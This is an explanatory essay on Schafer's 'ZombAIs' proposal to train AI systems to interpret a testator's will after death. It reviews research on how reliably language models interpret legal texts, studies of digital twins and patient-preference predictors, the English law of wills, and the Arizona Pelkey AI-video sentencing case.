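# Burkhard Schafer's "ZombAIs": Legal Expert Systems as Representatives of the Dead

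## Why the paper turns from computer judges to wills

Burkhard Schafer's *ZombAIs* is a ten-page article about using computers to interpret wills. Schafer, professor of computational legal theory at the University of Edinburgh, published it in August 2010 in a special section on zombies in SCRIPTed, a journal of law and technology. He proposed that people could train a computer on their values while alive, so that after their death it could answer questions about what they had meant by the words of their will. Schafer calls such a program a legal expert system, the usual name for software that applies legal rules or knowledge to the facts of a case and suggests an answer.

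### What a will leaves open

In a will, a person called the testator sets out who will receive their property after death, and an executor carries out the will. A testator who also wants to control how the heirs use the property can create a trust. The settlor, who puts the property into the trust, writes its rules, and a trustee holds and manages the property for others under those rules.

A will has to convey the intentions of the person who wrote it to people who will read it after that person has died. Schafer treats this as partly a problem of communication technology. Writing, archives and, more recently, video recordings have each eased the problem a little, but none of them lets the reader ask the dead person a question.

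Schafer's example is a testator who leaves everything to "my grandchildren". After the death, it emerges that a son had a child outside marriage and hid the child from the family. The will's wording could be read to include or exclude this child. The testator never considered the case, so there may be no past intention to discover, and the court can only guess what the testator would have said if asked. It can gather evidence of the testator's beliefs and values, but Schafer thinks some speculation will always remain. The judge is then in much the same position as one applying an Act of Parliament to something Parliament never considered, a problem programmers had already worked on for decades.

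### The computer judge and its obstacles

Early researchers in AI and law hoped to build a "computer judge", a program that would take a general rule and the facts of a case and produce the correct decision. *Legal interpretation and AI* (Janeček and Sartor, 2026) describes systems from the 1970s to 1990s in which human experts wrote legal knowledge down as formal rules and the program drew inferences from them. Given the rule "no vehicles in the park" and a visitor with a bicycle, such a program cannot proceed until it has been told whether a bicycle is a vehicle. Either it asks the user, or an engineer has already added a rule that bicycles count. In both cases a human does the interpreting, and the engineer's rule will also exclude a small child's bicycle that a park keeper would have let through.

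Schafer gives four reasons why the project stalled. First, legislators cannot foresee every case, so they write vaguely, and a program would need the rules that guide interpretation as well as the rules it interprets. Second, judges also rely on values, both those implicit in the legal system and their own moral and political commitments. Third, describing the facts often partly decides the legal question. Once the child's machine is described as a toy, for example, it hardly counts as a vehicle. Finally, the best experts can rationally disagree, as when an appeal court splits and could clearly have reached the opposite result. It is then unclear whose knowledge the programmer should put in, or when the program counts as working correctly.

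Researchers made progress on parts of this. Layman Allen worked on ambiguities of sentence structure. Janeček and Sartor illustrate his approach with the sentence "Individuals with a degree in law and in computing may apply", which could mean that applicants need one degree or two. Rewriting it with an explicit AND or OR removes the ambiguity, but someone must first choose between them, and the method doesn't clarify a vague word like "vehicle".

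Another approach was to have the computer learn from examples, as neural networks do, but Schafer points to a shortage of material. Courts do not publish most of their decisions. Appeal courts, which settle the meaning of words, hear only selected cases. Their reasoning is often unclear and can create new ambiguities, and researchers cannot normally ask the judge to explain. An obvious test for a computer judge would be whether it predicts what real judges decide, but that would require predicting the beliefs of future judges who are still unknown.

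### Why Split-Up worked

One learning system that did succeed was Split-Up, an Australian program that John Zeleznikow and Andrew Stranieri described in 1995. It combined neural networks with rules to estimate how a court would divide a couple's property on divorce. Schafer attributes its success to the choice of subject. Split-Up learned from courts of first instance, which decide many cases and mostly apply settled law to complicated facts. The hard part for lawyers there is keeping track of many factors, such as who contributed what to the family home, and computers are good at that. The rules also often explicitly call for arithmetic.

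The results are also a matter of degree. A judge can award 55% or 60% of the property, so it makes sense to ask what a parent with custody gets on average after six years of marriage. That figure helps someone decide whether to go to court, although their own judge may depart from it considerably. Split-Up's makers sold it only as a decision support tool. An average doesn't help with the hidden grandchild, because the question there is whether the grandchild inherits at all.

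Schafer calls the field's retreat to such tools its "new modesty". Programs helped a trained user check an argument, for instance for unanswered questions or circular premises, rather than interpreting the law themselves. He accepts the reasons for the retreat but suspects that researchers gave up too early on theoretically sound work. He concludes from Split-Up that the right subject can make a method work, so he looks for a subject in which interpretation is still the task but the obstacles are smaller.

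### One person as norm-giver and norm-interpreter

Schafer's solution is to reduce the number of people involved. A parliament makes a statute, and future judges whose identities are unknown will interpret it. Suppose instead that the same person lays down the rule (the norm-giver) and decides what it means in a particular case (the norm-interpreter), and that this person is known and available for questioning. The programmer can then ask them about any number of hypothetical cases and use each answer as a training example. The dispute about correctness also goes away, because the program is right if it predicts what this person would say, and they can confirm whether it does.

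Schafer explains the difference through voice recognition as it stood in 2010. Speaker-independent software, such as a bank's telephone line, had to understand any caller, so it was limited to a small set of words like "overdraft" and "mortgage". Speaker-dependent software learned one user's accent from test sentences. It handled a much larger vocabulary more accurately, but was useless to everyone else. The computer judge was like speaker-independent software because it was supposed to work for any law and any judge. Schafer wants a system more like the speaker-dependent kind. The comparison is dated, because phones now transcribe strangers without training, and something similar has happened in legal interpretation.

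In private law, ordinary people can be both norm-giver and norm-interpreter, since they make binding rules for themselves through contracts, wills and trusts. Schafer thinks a machine adds little to contracts, because the parties can usually explain what they meant. A dead testator cannot do this, and neither can someone who has left a living will, which gives instructions about medical treatment for a time when they can no longer decide or communicate. These people have to be questioned in advance, rather as the hero of the film *Total Recall* (1990), about to lose his memory, records a video telling his future self how to understand his orders.

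Turning from judges to wills helps with some of the four obstacles more than others. The words of a will are still vague, but the testator can say how they apply. The computer has only one person's values to learn, and that person can settle disputed answers, at least during training. Whether a court would defer to the machine is a separate legal question. The obstacle about facts and norms remains almost unchanged. After the testator dies, someone else has to choose how to describe the new situation to the computer, and the same child might be described as "a child he never knew existed" or "his son's eldest". Schafer does not return to this problem.

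### The general interpreter returns

In 2010 Schafer wrote that reviving the computer judge seemed unfeasible on conceptual, philosophical, methodological and ethical grounds. As a prediction about what computers would be able to do, this has not held up. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, will interpret any clause a user pastes in, without anyone first writing rules for them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment on 31 US federal judges, and found that precedent strongly affected its decisions.

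The best-known proposal for interpretation is *Generative Interpretation*, in which the American contract scholars Arbel and Hoffman (2024) argued that courts could use language models to estimate what the parties to a contract had meant. One of their cases was the Hurricane Katrina litigation over whether "flood" in an insurance exclusion covered water from levees that failed through human negligence. They measured how closely ten models associated the clause with various causes of damage, found no clear divide between natural and human causes, and took this as inexpensive evidence for the court's ruling that the cause did not matter. They added that the tools still needed development and validation.

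In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein reran the flood measurement with two different but reasonable technical choices, and the result reversed. They also revisited a prenuptial agreement that counted the years of marriage up to the filing for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn, and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. The OpenAI model that Arbel and Hoffman used had assigned a probability of 94.72% to the word "second" and 0.68% to "first". A later version of the same model gave "first" more than twice the probability of "second". When the question was multiple-choice, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 models mostly chose option A, regardless of which answer was listed there.

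Grimmelmann and colleagues call this the reliability gap. They also describe an epistemic gap, in which a perfectly consistent method may still measure the wrong thing. For example, even a flawless survey of cereal buyers can't be used to find the temperature of the sun.

In October 2025, Purushothama, Min and colleagues reported a larger test of the same kind in *Not ready for the bench*. They gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios and asked about each in nine wordings. The models were eight versions of Llama 3, two each of OLMo-2 and Gemma, and one each of Ministral, GPT-2 and GPT-4. Only nine of the 2,070 model-scenario pairings produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. That figure slightly overstates the inconsistency, because several wordings used negation or asked whether the model disagreed. Without the four most troublesome wordings, about a third of the pairings were unanimous.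 GPT-4 was by far the most consistent model, giving the same verdict in at least eight wordings for about half the scenarios. At its best it matched the human majority 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

These models are old, and the 2025 test included no "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. Researchers have since tested newer models, but on other tasks, so the results don't show how the nine wordings would fare today. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tests six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, on applying written rules to Korean customer-support conversations. When given the same request three times, five of the six scored 0.85 or more on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But when a customer had described an exception only indirectly, the share of verdicts that followed the literal reading ranged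 from 43% to 92%, depending on the model. Consistent answers can also be wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a system named Jev answered one question about each of 93 contracts twelve times. It gave the same answer every time for 84 of them, and 17 of those answers were wrong.

The most serious reply to the critics addresses the lack of a test of correctness. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to choose among four versions of it. Ordinary readers were right 55% of the time and lawyers 59%. Six models (Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1) together reached 88%. The comparison with humans covered only three contracts, but the models did as well on 119 others, most of them filed in 2026. Arbel and Hoffman suggest using the same method for wills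 and trusts. This reduces Schafer's problem that the right answer can't be known, at least for things the author did decide. But the question of the unknown grandchild may have no right answer, and Arbel and Hoffman can only argue that success with hidden terms probably carries over to terms that nobody wrote.

Courts have been slower than scholars to move beyond the new modesty about legal AI. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports on a survey of US federal judges dated March 2026. Legal research was the most common use among judges who had taken up AI, and under 5% used it to inform or make decisions.

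General interpreters still do worse when someone's meaning is unusual, as Schafer's comparison with voice recognition would lead one to expect. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 questions about what is legally reasonable to 26 models and 500 people. The models' answers broadly tracked the people's, but they varied less and were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of their models' success came from general expectations about how deals look and one-third from the particular contract. The models found the hidden clause 94% of the time when it followed the usual practice and 60% of the time when it didn't, which is still far better than guessing. All six missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed a standard term. A testator with unusual ideas about who counts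 as family has written a similar kind of clause, and a model that has only the will to go on would tend to give it the ordinary meaning.

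## How the system would be trained and tested on one person

Schafer takes about a page to describe how his system would be trained. The owner would answer questions, a neural network would learn from the answers, and the owner would then correct the network until its answers seemed good enough. Schafer did not build the system, so the evidence on how well it might work comes from later experiments done for other purposes.

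### Learning from the owner's answers

The owner starts by answering standard yes-or-no questions, such as whether nature is more important than nurture, and moral dilemmas, such as whether to save a relative or a friend from a burning building. The questions can become more and more subtle, and the owner can spend as long on them as they like. Schafer expected experimental philosophy, where researchers put questions like these to large numbers of people in different cultures, to help develop the method.

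During training, a program compares the network's answer to each question with the owner's. When the two differ, it slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network. After many rounds, the network should reproduce the owner's answers and, ideally, answer similar new questions correctly. But one person can supply only a limited number of examples. Someone who answered a question a minute for ten hours would produce 600. Recent experiments mostly avoid this limit by starting with a language model that is already trained and including the person's answers in the prompt with each new question.

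Schafer would combine the network with logical rules from older legal AI. He gives no details, but the rules might, for example, assign each grandchild an equal share, while the network predicts whom the owner would count as a grandchild.

Next, the system proposes its own answers to new cases and the owner marks them right or wrong. The network learns from these corrections, and the ratio of right to wrong answers measures its accuracy. The owner alone decides when the system is good enough to act as their legal representative.

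The score should count only the network's first answer to each new case, because a case it has already learned from no longer tests it. The owner also sees the network's answer before deciding whether it is right, so a plausible answer may persuade them.

An experiment by researchers in Singapore suggests how much this can matter. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) had 15 people aged 41 to 68 train an AI agent to decide for them whether doctors should try to resuscitate them. Participants stated what mattered to them in daily life, their goals for care, and how much pain and cost they would accept to live longer. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last few weeks of life with relatives who disagreed. In each scenario, they made their own choice before seeing the agent's, then said whether they agreed with it and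 why. The agent used GPT-4o, and its prompt included the feedback from the previous round.

Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions, or 86.7%. But they had already read the agent's choice and its reasons, and in nine of the 65 cases they had originally chosen the opposite. The agent matched their independent choices in only 56 of 75 cases, about 75%. With hindsight, giving everyone the most popular choice for each scenario would have matched 53. The study is too small for a difference of three to mean much, so it is weak evidence that the agent had learned how each person differed from the others.

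The nine changes of mind may have been improvements, if the agent's reasons helped people think. For Schafer, however, the owner's opinion is the only standard of correctness, so a machine that persuades the owner also raises its own score. The owner should write down an answer before seeing the machine's, and the score should use that answer.

### The unknown grandchild as a prediction problem

For the gift to "my grandchildren", the system has to predict what the testator would have said about a grandchild he did not know existed. If someone asked him about that situation during training, a lawyer could add his answer to the will. The system becomes useful when nobody asked, and then it has to generalise from his answers to other questions.

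Suppose he said that an adopted grandchild he has known for years should inherit, and that a stepgrandchild he has never met should not. Both answers fit the rule that his grandchildren are his children's children by birth or adoption. They also fit the rule that his grandchildren are the children he has a relationship with. The unknown grandchild inherits under the first rule but not the second, and the training answers do not settle which rule is his. Asking about a biological grandchild he had never met would settle it, but that is almost the disputed question itself, while asking whether he would save a relative from a burning building is hardly relevant.

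Schafer expected the choice of training questions to be the greatest technical problem, because the questions have to lead the system to the right general rules.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Schafer suggests two standards for success. In theory, the system would already succeed if it predicted the owner's interpretation better than a third party, such as a judge, who never knew the owner and had only the text of the will. But for legal and evidentiary reasons, one might require it to do better than chance, and so meet the "preponderance of evidence" standard, under which a claim must be more likely true than not.

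Schafer does not say how to compare the system with a judge. One way would be to give lawyers the will and a set of questions that the testator has already answered, and see whether the lawyers' answers or the system's match the testator's more often. This would be a fairly easy test for the system, because a real court could also hear evidence about the testator's beliefs and family.

A system can beat chance without meeting the preponderance standard. If a question has four possible answers, a system that is right 40% of the time beats chance but is usually wrong. Even with yes-or-no questions, an accuracy score only estimates the chance of being right on a question picked at random from the same set as the test questions. A question that reaches a court is not picked at random. It gets there because the will is unclear and nobody foresaw the case, which are also reasons to expect the system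 to be less accurate on it.

In an invented example, an owner answers a long list of yes-or-no questions, and the programmer keeps 200 of them out of the training. The system matches the owner's answers on 164 of those 200, and a model of an average person of the same age, sex and background matches 150. When the programmer asks the owner the same 200 questions a few weeks later, the owner gives the same answer to 180. Twenty of the 200 questions are about kinship, and the system matches the owner on 11 of them.

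The 164 matches give the system an accuracy of 82%. The owner's 180 matches, or 90%, measure self-consistency, meaning how often a person gives the same answer when someone asks again. This puts the system's score in proportion, since no machine can be expected to predict answers that the owner gives almost at random. (It is not a strict ceiling. If the owner slips at random on about 5% of answers each time, the two sets will match about 90% of the time, but a machine that always gave the owner's usual answer would match about 95%.)

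Dividing 164 by 180 gives a relative accuracy of 91%. The model of an average person scores 83% by the same calculation, so the 91% does not mean the system has captured 91% of the owner's outlook. The personal training added 14 correct answers out of 200.

The system answers 11 of the 20 kinship questions correctly (55%), compared with 85% of the other 180. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 41% of the time. With so few questions, the system's true rate on kinship could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%, and it would have to score 55% on nearly 400 such questions before luck became an unlikely explanation. The overall score of 82% would therefore mislead anyone deciding about the grandchild, and even the 55% is an average over questions that may not resemble the grandchild's case.

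It would help if the system gave a probability with each answer. The programmer could then use similar questions to check whether answers with a stated probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

### Experiments with digital twins

Researchers have tested this kind of prediction on a large scale with "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 people in the United States 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other matters. They withheld from the twins the answers to 88 questions, taken from classic experiments on decision-making and a shopping study, and asked people those questions again a few weeks later. On a scale that gives partial credit for near misses, the twins scored 71.72%, which is about 88% of the 81.72% that people's own second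 answers scored.

Random answers scored 59.17%, and the twins closed only a little over half of the gap between that score and the people's own self-consistency. The test also did not show how much of the twins' score came from information about the individual.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing news. On the same kind of scale, twins given a person's full set of answers scored 0.748, twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, the model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the person it represented.

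The twins reproduced the differences between people better when they had the full set of answers. The correlation between twins and humans, which would be 1 if the twins reproduced these differences perfectly, was about 0.20 with the full answers, 0.145 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal information. But twins can reproduce the differences and still get the answers wrong. If two people rate something 2 and 4 out of 7 and their twins rate it 3 and 5, the twins have the difference right but are no more accurate than if both had answered 3. Accuracy matters more here because an executor needs the actual answer.

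Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the original test with several other models and got 67.8% to 72.0%, with mostly weak correlations on individual questions. Stronger models have come out since, but these results suggest that the main obstacle was not a lack of general ability.

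Average scores can be especially misleading about unusual people. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models read the posts of 125 Facebook users and fill in a personality questionnaire for each of them. On openness to experience, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 from drawing scores at random from the general population. However, two smaller models did better, at 0.47, without reading any posts. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 for the least open quarter, as one would expect if it gave nearly everyone a fairly high score.

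These models are old, and Facebook posts are a poor substitute for answers to well-chosen questions, so the result is weak evidence of how well Schafer's system would do. The warning about averages still applies, because testators with unusual views about family most need a personal system, and a system can do well on average and still fail to predict them.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got more encouraging results in *Synthetic Personalities*, where they built twins of 500 respondents to a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-back questions. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.20 in the new studies. The test questions came from the same survey as the training answers, which probably made them easier. Once the twins had the most informative three-quarters of the answers, adding more helped less and less. Zhang and Ma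 similarly found that, for predicting answers to a personality test, the most relevant information about a person worked nearly as well as everything available. An owner who wants the system to interpret a gift to grandchildren should probably spend the ten hours on questions about family rather than questions about nature and nurture.

### Predicting what patients want

For a living will, the natural comparison is with the relatives who would otherwise speak for the patient. Ahmad (2025), citing a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues, writes in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* that the accuracy of such surrogates rarely exceeds 68%. Sim and colleagues' agent achieved 75%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different people and scenarios. In a fair test, each participant's relatives would predict the same decisions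 as the agent.

Ahmad also points out that some errors are worse than others, although an accuracy score counts them all the same. If a system wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse resuscitation, the patient may die, whereas doctors and family can still review the opposite mistake.

The main proposal in this area is the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, a language model further trained on a patient's own emails, posts, records and other data. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if the data reveal what the patient wanted, people can look at the data directly, and if not, the predictor has no personal basis for its prediction.

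Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. If Alice messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than such paralysis, her family should read that message, with its date and context. A prediction would only hide where the answer came from. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model relies on patterns in its general training data, and the family cannot tell. In a third version, Alice has often repeated her church's teaching that withdrawing life support is a sin, but has recently confided doubts to a friend. The model would tend to repeat the church's teaching because she expressed it more often.

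Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's data and quote relevant statements for and against the treatment, each with its date and source. Doctors and family would then decide what the statements mean. This is riskier for privacy, because relatives may read things the patient never wanted them to see. It may also leave the doctors and family undecided, which she considers better than false certainty.

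Replying to critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the P4's proposers, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), accept that nobody can check a prediction with a patient who can no longer answer, but point out that the same is true of a relative's guess. The best available test is to put hypothetical scenarios to people who can still decide, and compare their answers with the predictions of machines and relatives. Earp and colleagues report that an early prototype by Starke and colleagues, which used a different kind of machine learning, was up to 70.6% accurate, about as good as human surrogates or better.

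Earp and colleagues also say that a P4 could be trained on interviews and questionnaires instead of social media. They cite an experiment in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built twins from the transcripts. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that these twins had a relative accuracy of 83% on a general social survey, compared with 74% for twins given only demographic information. That is a much larger gain from personal information than Peng and colleagues found, but it was measured on an established survey rather than on new studies.

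Marchegiani's argument is weakest where a person never addressed the disputed question but said many things that together suggest an answer. She would show the family those statements and let them draw the conclusion. The disagreement is then about whether a model or the family should draw it, and experiments can test which does it better.

Schafer's system would have an advantage over one that learns from old emails, because the owner knows what the answers are for, can address questions about the will directly, and can test the system while alive. The system would be less likely to treat a joke as a considered opinion. But the objection that prediction is unnecessary applies even more strongly to his system, because an executor could simply read the owner's answer to every well-chosen training question.

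It is also unclear what the system should predict. Earp and colleagues want to predict which treatment fits the patient's deeper values, which may differ from what the patient would have said. A fear of needles, for example, should not rule out a treatment the patient would otherwise want. Schafer's test cannot make this distinction because it only checks whether the system's answers match the owner's. A testator who was furious with his son for hiding a child might exclude the child in anger, and the test would count a prediction of that choice as correct.

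The best design would probably combine retrieval and prediction. The system would keep every answer with its date, and the executor would first look for answers that bear on the dispute. The system would offer a prediction only if none of those answers settled the dispute, and it would also report how accurate its predictions had been on similar questions.

The system could also help the testator close many gaps before death. Earp and colleagues mention Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a predictor could fill in an advance directive, a record of treatment wishes, while the person can still approve or change each entry. For a will, the system could guess what the testator would want in hundreds of unlikely family situations, such as the discovery of an unknown grandchild. The testator would correct the wrong guesses, and a lawyer could put the important answers into the will.

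## Whether a machine's answer could count in law

An answer that a lawyer copies into the will before the testator signs it has the same force as the rest of the will. But if the trained system gives an answer only after the testator's death, the answer's legal standing depends on the system's role, and Schafer's paper mixes several roles.

### Evidence, representative or trustee

A court might treat the machine's answer as one piece of evidence of what the testator meant. The court might instead treat the system as a representative, whose statements count as the testator's own. Or the system might serve as executor or trustee, and then it would have to hold property, make decisions and be accountable to the heirs for its mistakes.

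The paper's title calls the systems "representatives", and Schafer writes of an owner entrusting the system to act as "my legal representative". But in his grandchildren example, someone else asks the system a question and gets an opinion. He sums up the design as a system that can help a judge interpret the will. It never pays a debt, signs a document or hands over property. So his proposal is mostly about evidence, which a judge can reject if it is bad, whereas a representative's word would be binding.

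### Agents and dead principals

Schafer draws on a debate about software agents, programs that act with some independence, to discuss the system's legal status. In law, an agent acts for a principal and can bind them. A contract needs an offer, but if an online shop's program offers a customer a price that nobody at the shop has seen, it is unclear who made the offer.

Schafer cites Wettig and Zehender (2004) for the view that the program could make a valid offer only if the law recognised it as a legal person, something that can have its own rights and duties, as a company can. He cites Sartor (2009) for the opposing view that the program simply conveys its owner's intentions, so the shop made the offer by using the program, much as it would by printing a price list.

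Both views concern a living owner. In English law, as in most systems, an agent's authority normally ends when the principal dies, because the agent's acts count as the principal's own and a dead person can no longer make a contract. The exceptions are narrow. One is a power that a borrower gives a lender as security for a debt.

Executors are not an exception to this rule, because they are not the testator's agents. An executor's authority comes from the will and begins when the testator dies. The executor then holds the estate in their own name and is liable for what they do with it. Legal personality would therefore at most make the trained system eligible to be an executor, and would not make it the dead testator's agent.

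A living will is different because the patient is still alive. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets people appoint an attorney to make health decisions for them after they lose capacity. The attorney has to be an individual, which rules out software. But whoever makes the decision must consider the patient's past wishes and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the patient's choice. That is very close to what Schafer's system predicts, so its predictions have a clearer legal role in medical decisions than in a dispute over a will.

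### Whether a prediction is a record

Schafer thinks it "more appropriate, if less spectacular" to see the system as a new way to record its owner's wishes and intentions than as the owner's disembodied mind. This view is attractive because courts already know how to handle letters, diaries and lawyers' notes, and nobody has to invent a new kind of legal person.

In the same sentence, however, he accepts that the system would be "semi-autonomous" and would handle situations that its owner had not foreseen and his intent therefore did not cover. A record contains only what somebody put into it. If the testator said during training that an adopted grandchild should inherit, the stored answer records a wish. If the system later predicts that he would have excluded a grandchild he had never heard of, he had no wish on that point for it to report, so it has drawn an inference from the record,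 as a friend might after reading all his answers.

One could reply that the testator had a more general wish for the system to settle whatever he had not foreseen. He can record that wish, but he has then appointed the machine to decide, so the machine is no longer just a record of his wishes.

English courts have let a person decide a similar question. In *Re Tuck's Settlement Trusts* (1978), a baronet had set up a trust for his successors on condition that they married women of Jewish blood and faith, and had made a Chief Rabbi's decision conclusive in cases of doubt. The Court of Appeal upheld the trust, and two of the three judges relied on the Chief Rabbi clause. In *Re Wynn* (1952), however, a judge struck down a clause that gave trustees the final word on questions arising under a will, because it shut out the courts. A clause that let a machine decide whether the testator would have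 regarded someone as family looks more like *Tuck*, and one that let it interpret the whole will looks more like *Wynn*. To uphold even the narrower clause, a court would have to extend to software the power it allowed a religious authority.

A court would also handle stored answers and predictions differently as evidence. A stored answer is the testator's own statement. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, English civil courts can hear such a statement even though the testator can't be questioned, and they decide how much weight to give it. Since a prediction isn't a statement by any person, a court would probably treat it as a form of expert evidence and expect a specialist to explain how the system works and how often it has been right on similar questions.

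### The grandchild under English law

Under section 9 of the Wills Act 1837, a will in England and Wales must be in writing, and the testator must sign it or have someone else sign it, intending the signature to give effect to the will. Two witnesses must be present together when the testator signs or acknowledges the signature, and both must then sign the will. Nothing the system produces after the testator's death can meet these conditions, so the system can't add or remove an heir.

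The answers a testator gave to train the machine have a better chance of counting in law. A signed will can include another document by reference if that document already exists and the will clearly identifies it. A testator could use this rule to make a printed transcript of his answers part of the will. The rule would not cover answers he gave after signing, unless he signed a new will or a formal amendment, and it could never cover the machine's later predictions.

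That leaves the system as an aid to interpreting the will. A court starts with the words and the circumstances the testator knew about. Section 21 of the Administration of Justice Act 1982 admits direct evidence of the testator's intention only where part of the will is meaningless, where the wording is ambiguous on its face, or where other evidence shows that the wording is ambiguous in the circumstances. A court must therefore find the ambiguity without the machine's answer before it can consider that answer.

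This is a serious obstacle for the hidden grandchild. Schafer presents the meaning of "my grandchildren" as an open question and doesn't tie the example to any country. But in England and Wales, under the Family Law Reform Act 1987, words for family relationships in wills made since April 1988 apply whether or not the parents ever married, unless a contrary intention appears. By default, then, the son's child counts as a grandchild and takes a share.

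If the other grandchildren produced the system's prediction that the testator would have left this child out, they would first have to show that "my grandchildren" was ambiguous. His not knowing about the child hardly shows that, so the court would probably never look at the prediction. The grandchildren would also struggle to have the will corrected. Section 20 of the 1982 Act allows correction where a will fails to carry out the testator's intentions because of a clerical error or a failure to understand his instructions, but this will is worded exactly as he wanted.

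If the testator had written "my three grandchildren" and the hidden child made four, the words would no longer fit the family, so the court could find an ambiguity and hear evidence of his intention. If he had said while training the system that a grandchild he had never met should get nothing, that answer would be directly relevant. The case for admitting a prediction to the same effect would be weaker, because section 21 refers to the testator's intention and the system would be predicting one he never formed.

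German law, which Schafer mentions as a system that seeks the testator's true intent, leaves more room for a machine's answer. Its courts can fill a gap in a will by asking what the testator would have wanted if they had foreseen the new situation, as long as the will contains some hint of it. A good prediction would help courts answer that question.

In May 2025 the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended a new Wills Act in its report *Modernising Wills Law*. The Act would permit electronic wills if a reliable system links the signatures to the people who made them and protects the will from tampering. It would also let a court give effect to a record that doesn't meet the formal requirements for a will but sets out the dead person's intentions for their property.

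If Parliament enacted these changes, a stored training answer might sometimes qualify as such a record. The heirs would still have to show that the testator meant the answer to take effect on death, and he may only have meant to teach a computer how he thinks about families. The proposals would be much less help with predictions, because text that software generates after the testator's death does not record anything he decided.

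### The Pelkey sentencing

A criminal court in Arizona has already been shown an AI likeness of a dead man, though it was not a trained system of the kind Schafer describes. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage incident in 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI version of her brother spoke to the court. It introduced itself as an AI recreation, said it believed in forgiveness, and told Horcasitas that in another life the two men could have been friends.

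The opinions in the video came from Pelkey's sister, Wales, who told Gault (2026) in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* that she wrote the words herself. The technology supplied only his face and voice. Nobody had trained a model on Pelkey's opinions or tested whether it could predict them.

The judge said he loved the video, called it genuine, and spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas. He then imposed ten and a half years, the longest term available, although the prosecution had asked for nine. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) reports Wales as saying that she deliberately stopped short of having the likeness forgive Horcasitas, because she didn't know whether her brother would have done so. If so, the judge attributed to Pelkey a view that Wales had chosen to leave out of the script.

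In September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. It accepted the genuine footage of Pelkey in the video. According to the lawyer Evan Brown's summary, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (2026), the synthetic part was unreliable because it presented the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from the victim. Telling the judge that the video was artificial did not fix this.

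The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother and it reflected what she believed he would have said. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the court's reply that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between the family's belief and the victim's own voice. The Yale Review's *When AI Speaks for the Dead*, a critical essay on the original hearing, had already described Pelkey's image as a mask for his sister's voice. It argued that the ethical boundaries would have been much clearer if she had simply testified about what she thought he would have wanted. Wales has told Gault that she is prepared to read the script aloud herself at the new hearing.

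The ruling concerns criminal sentencing in one American state, so it does not bind courts that interpret wills. Its reasoning is still relevant to Schafer, who hoped that people could question the system in the owner's place and hear "an authentic account" of the owner's opinion. A system that answered in the testator's voice, saying "I would have left her out", would hide the fact that it was predicting this from his training answers. A written report that separated his answers from the prediction would avoid this problem. It could also include the system's test record, whereas Wales's script had none. The Arizona case also suggests that the form of the answer matters even when a professional judge decides alone.

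### A trustee trained by the settlor

In a May 2025 article, Stephen Murphy and David Hirsch, partners at the American law firm McGuireWoods, considered giving such a system a much larger role. They proposed "settlor-trained AI", which would learn from a settlor's emails, texts, journals and answers to hypothetical questions, then help run the trust after the settlor's death. The training resembles what Schafer had in mind, but adds the settlor's everyday writing.

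*Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (Murphy, 2025) illustrates the need with two historical trusts. Beryl Buck left a fortune to help the needy in one California county. After her death its value soared, and the trustees wanted to help people in other counties too. Joseph Pulitzer instructed his family to preserve his newspaper, *The World*, for reasons higher than profit, and then it began losing money. In both cases the trustees and courts had to work out what the settlor would have wanted. These are good examples of the problem, but each depended on one large question of interpretation, which a human trustee or a court could have put to a trained system without making the system a trustee.

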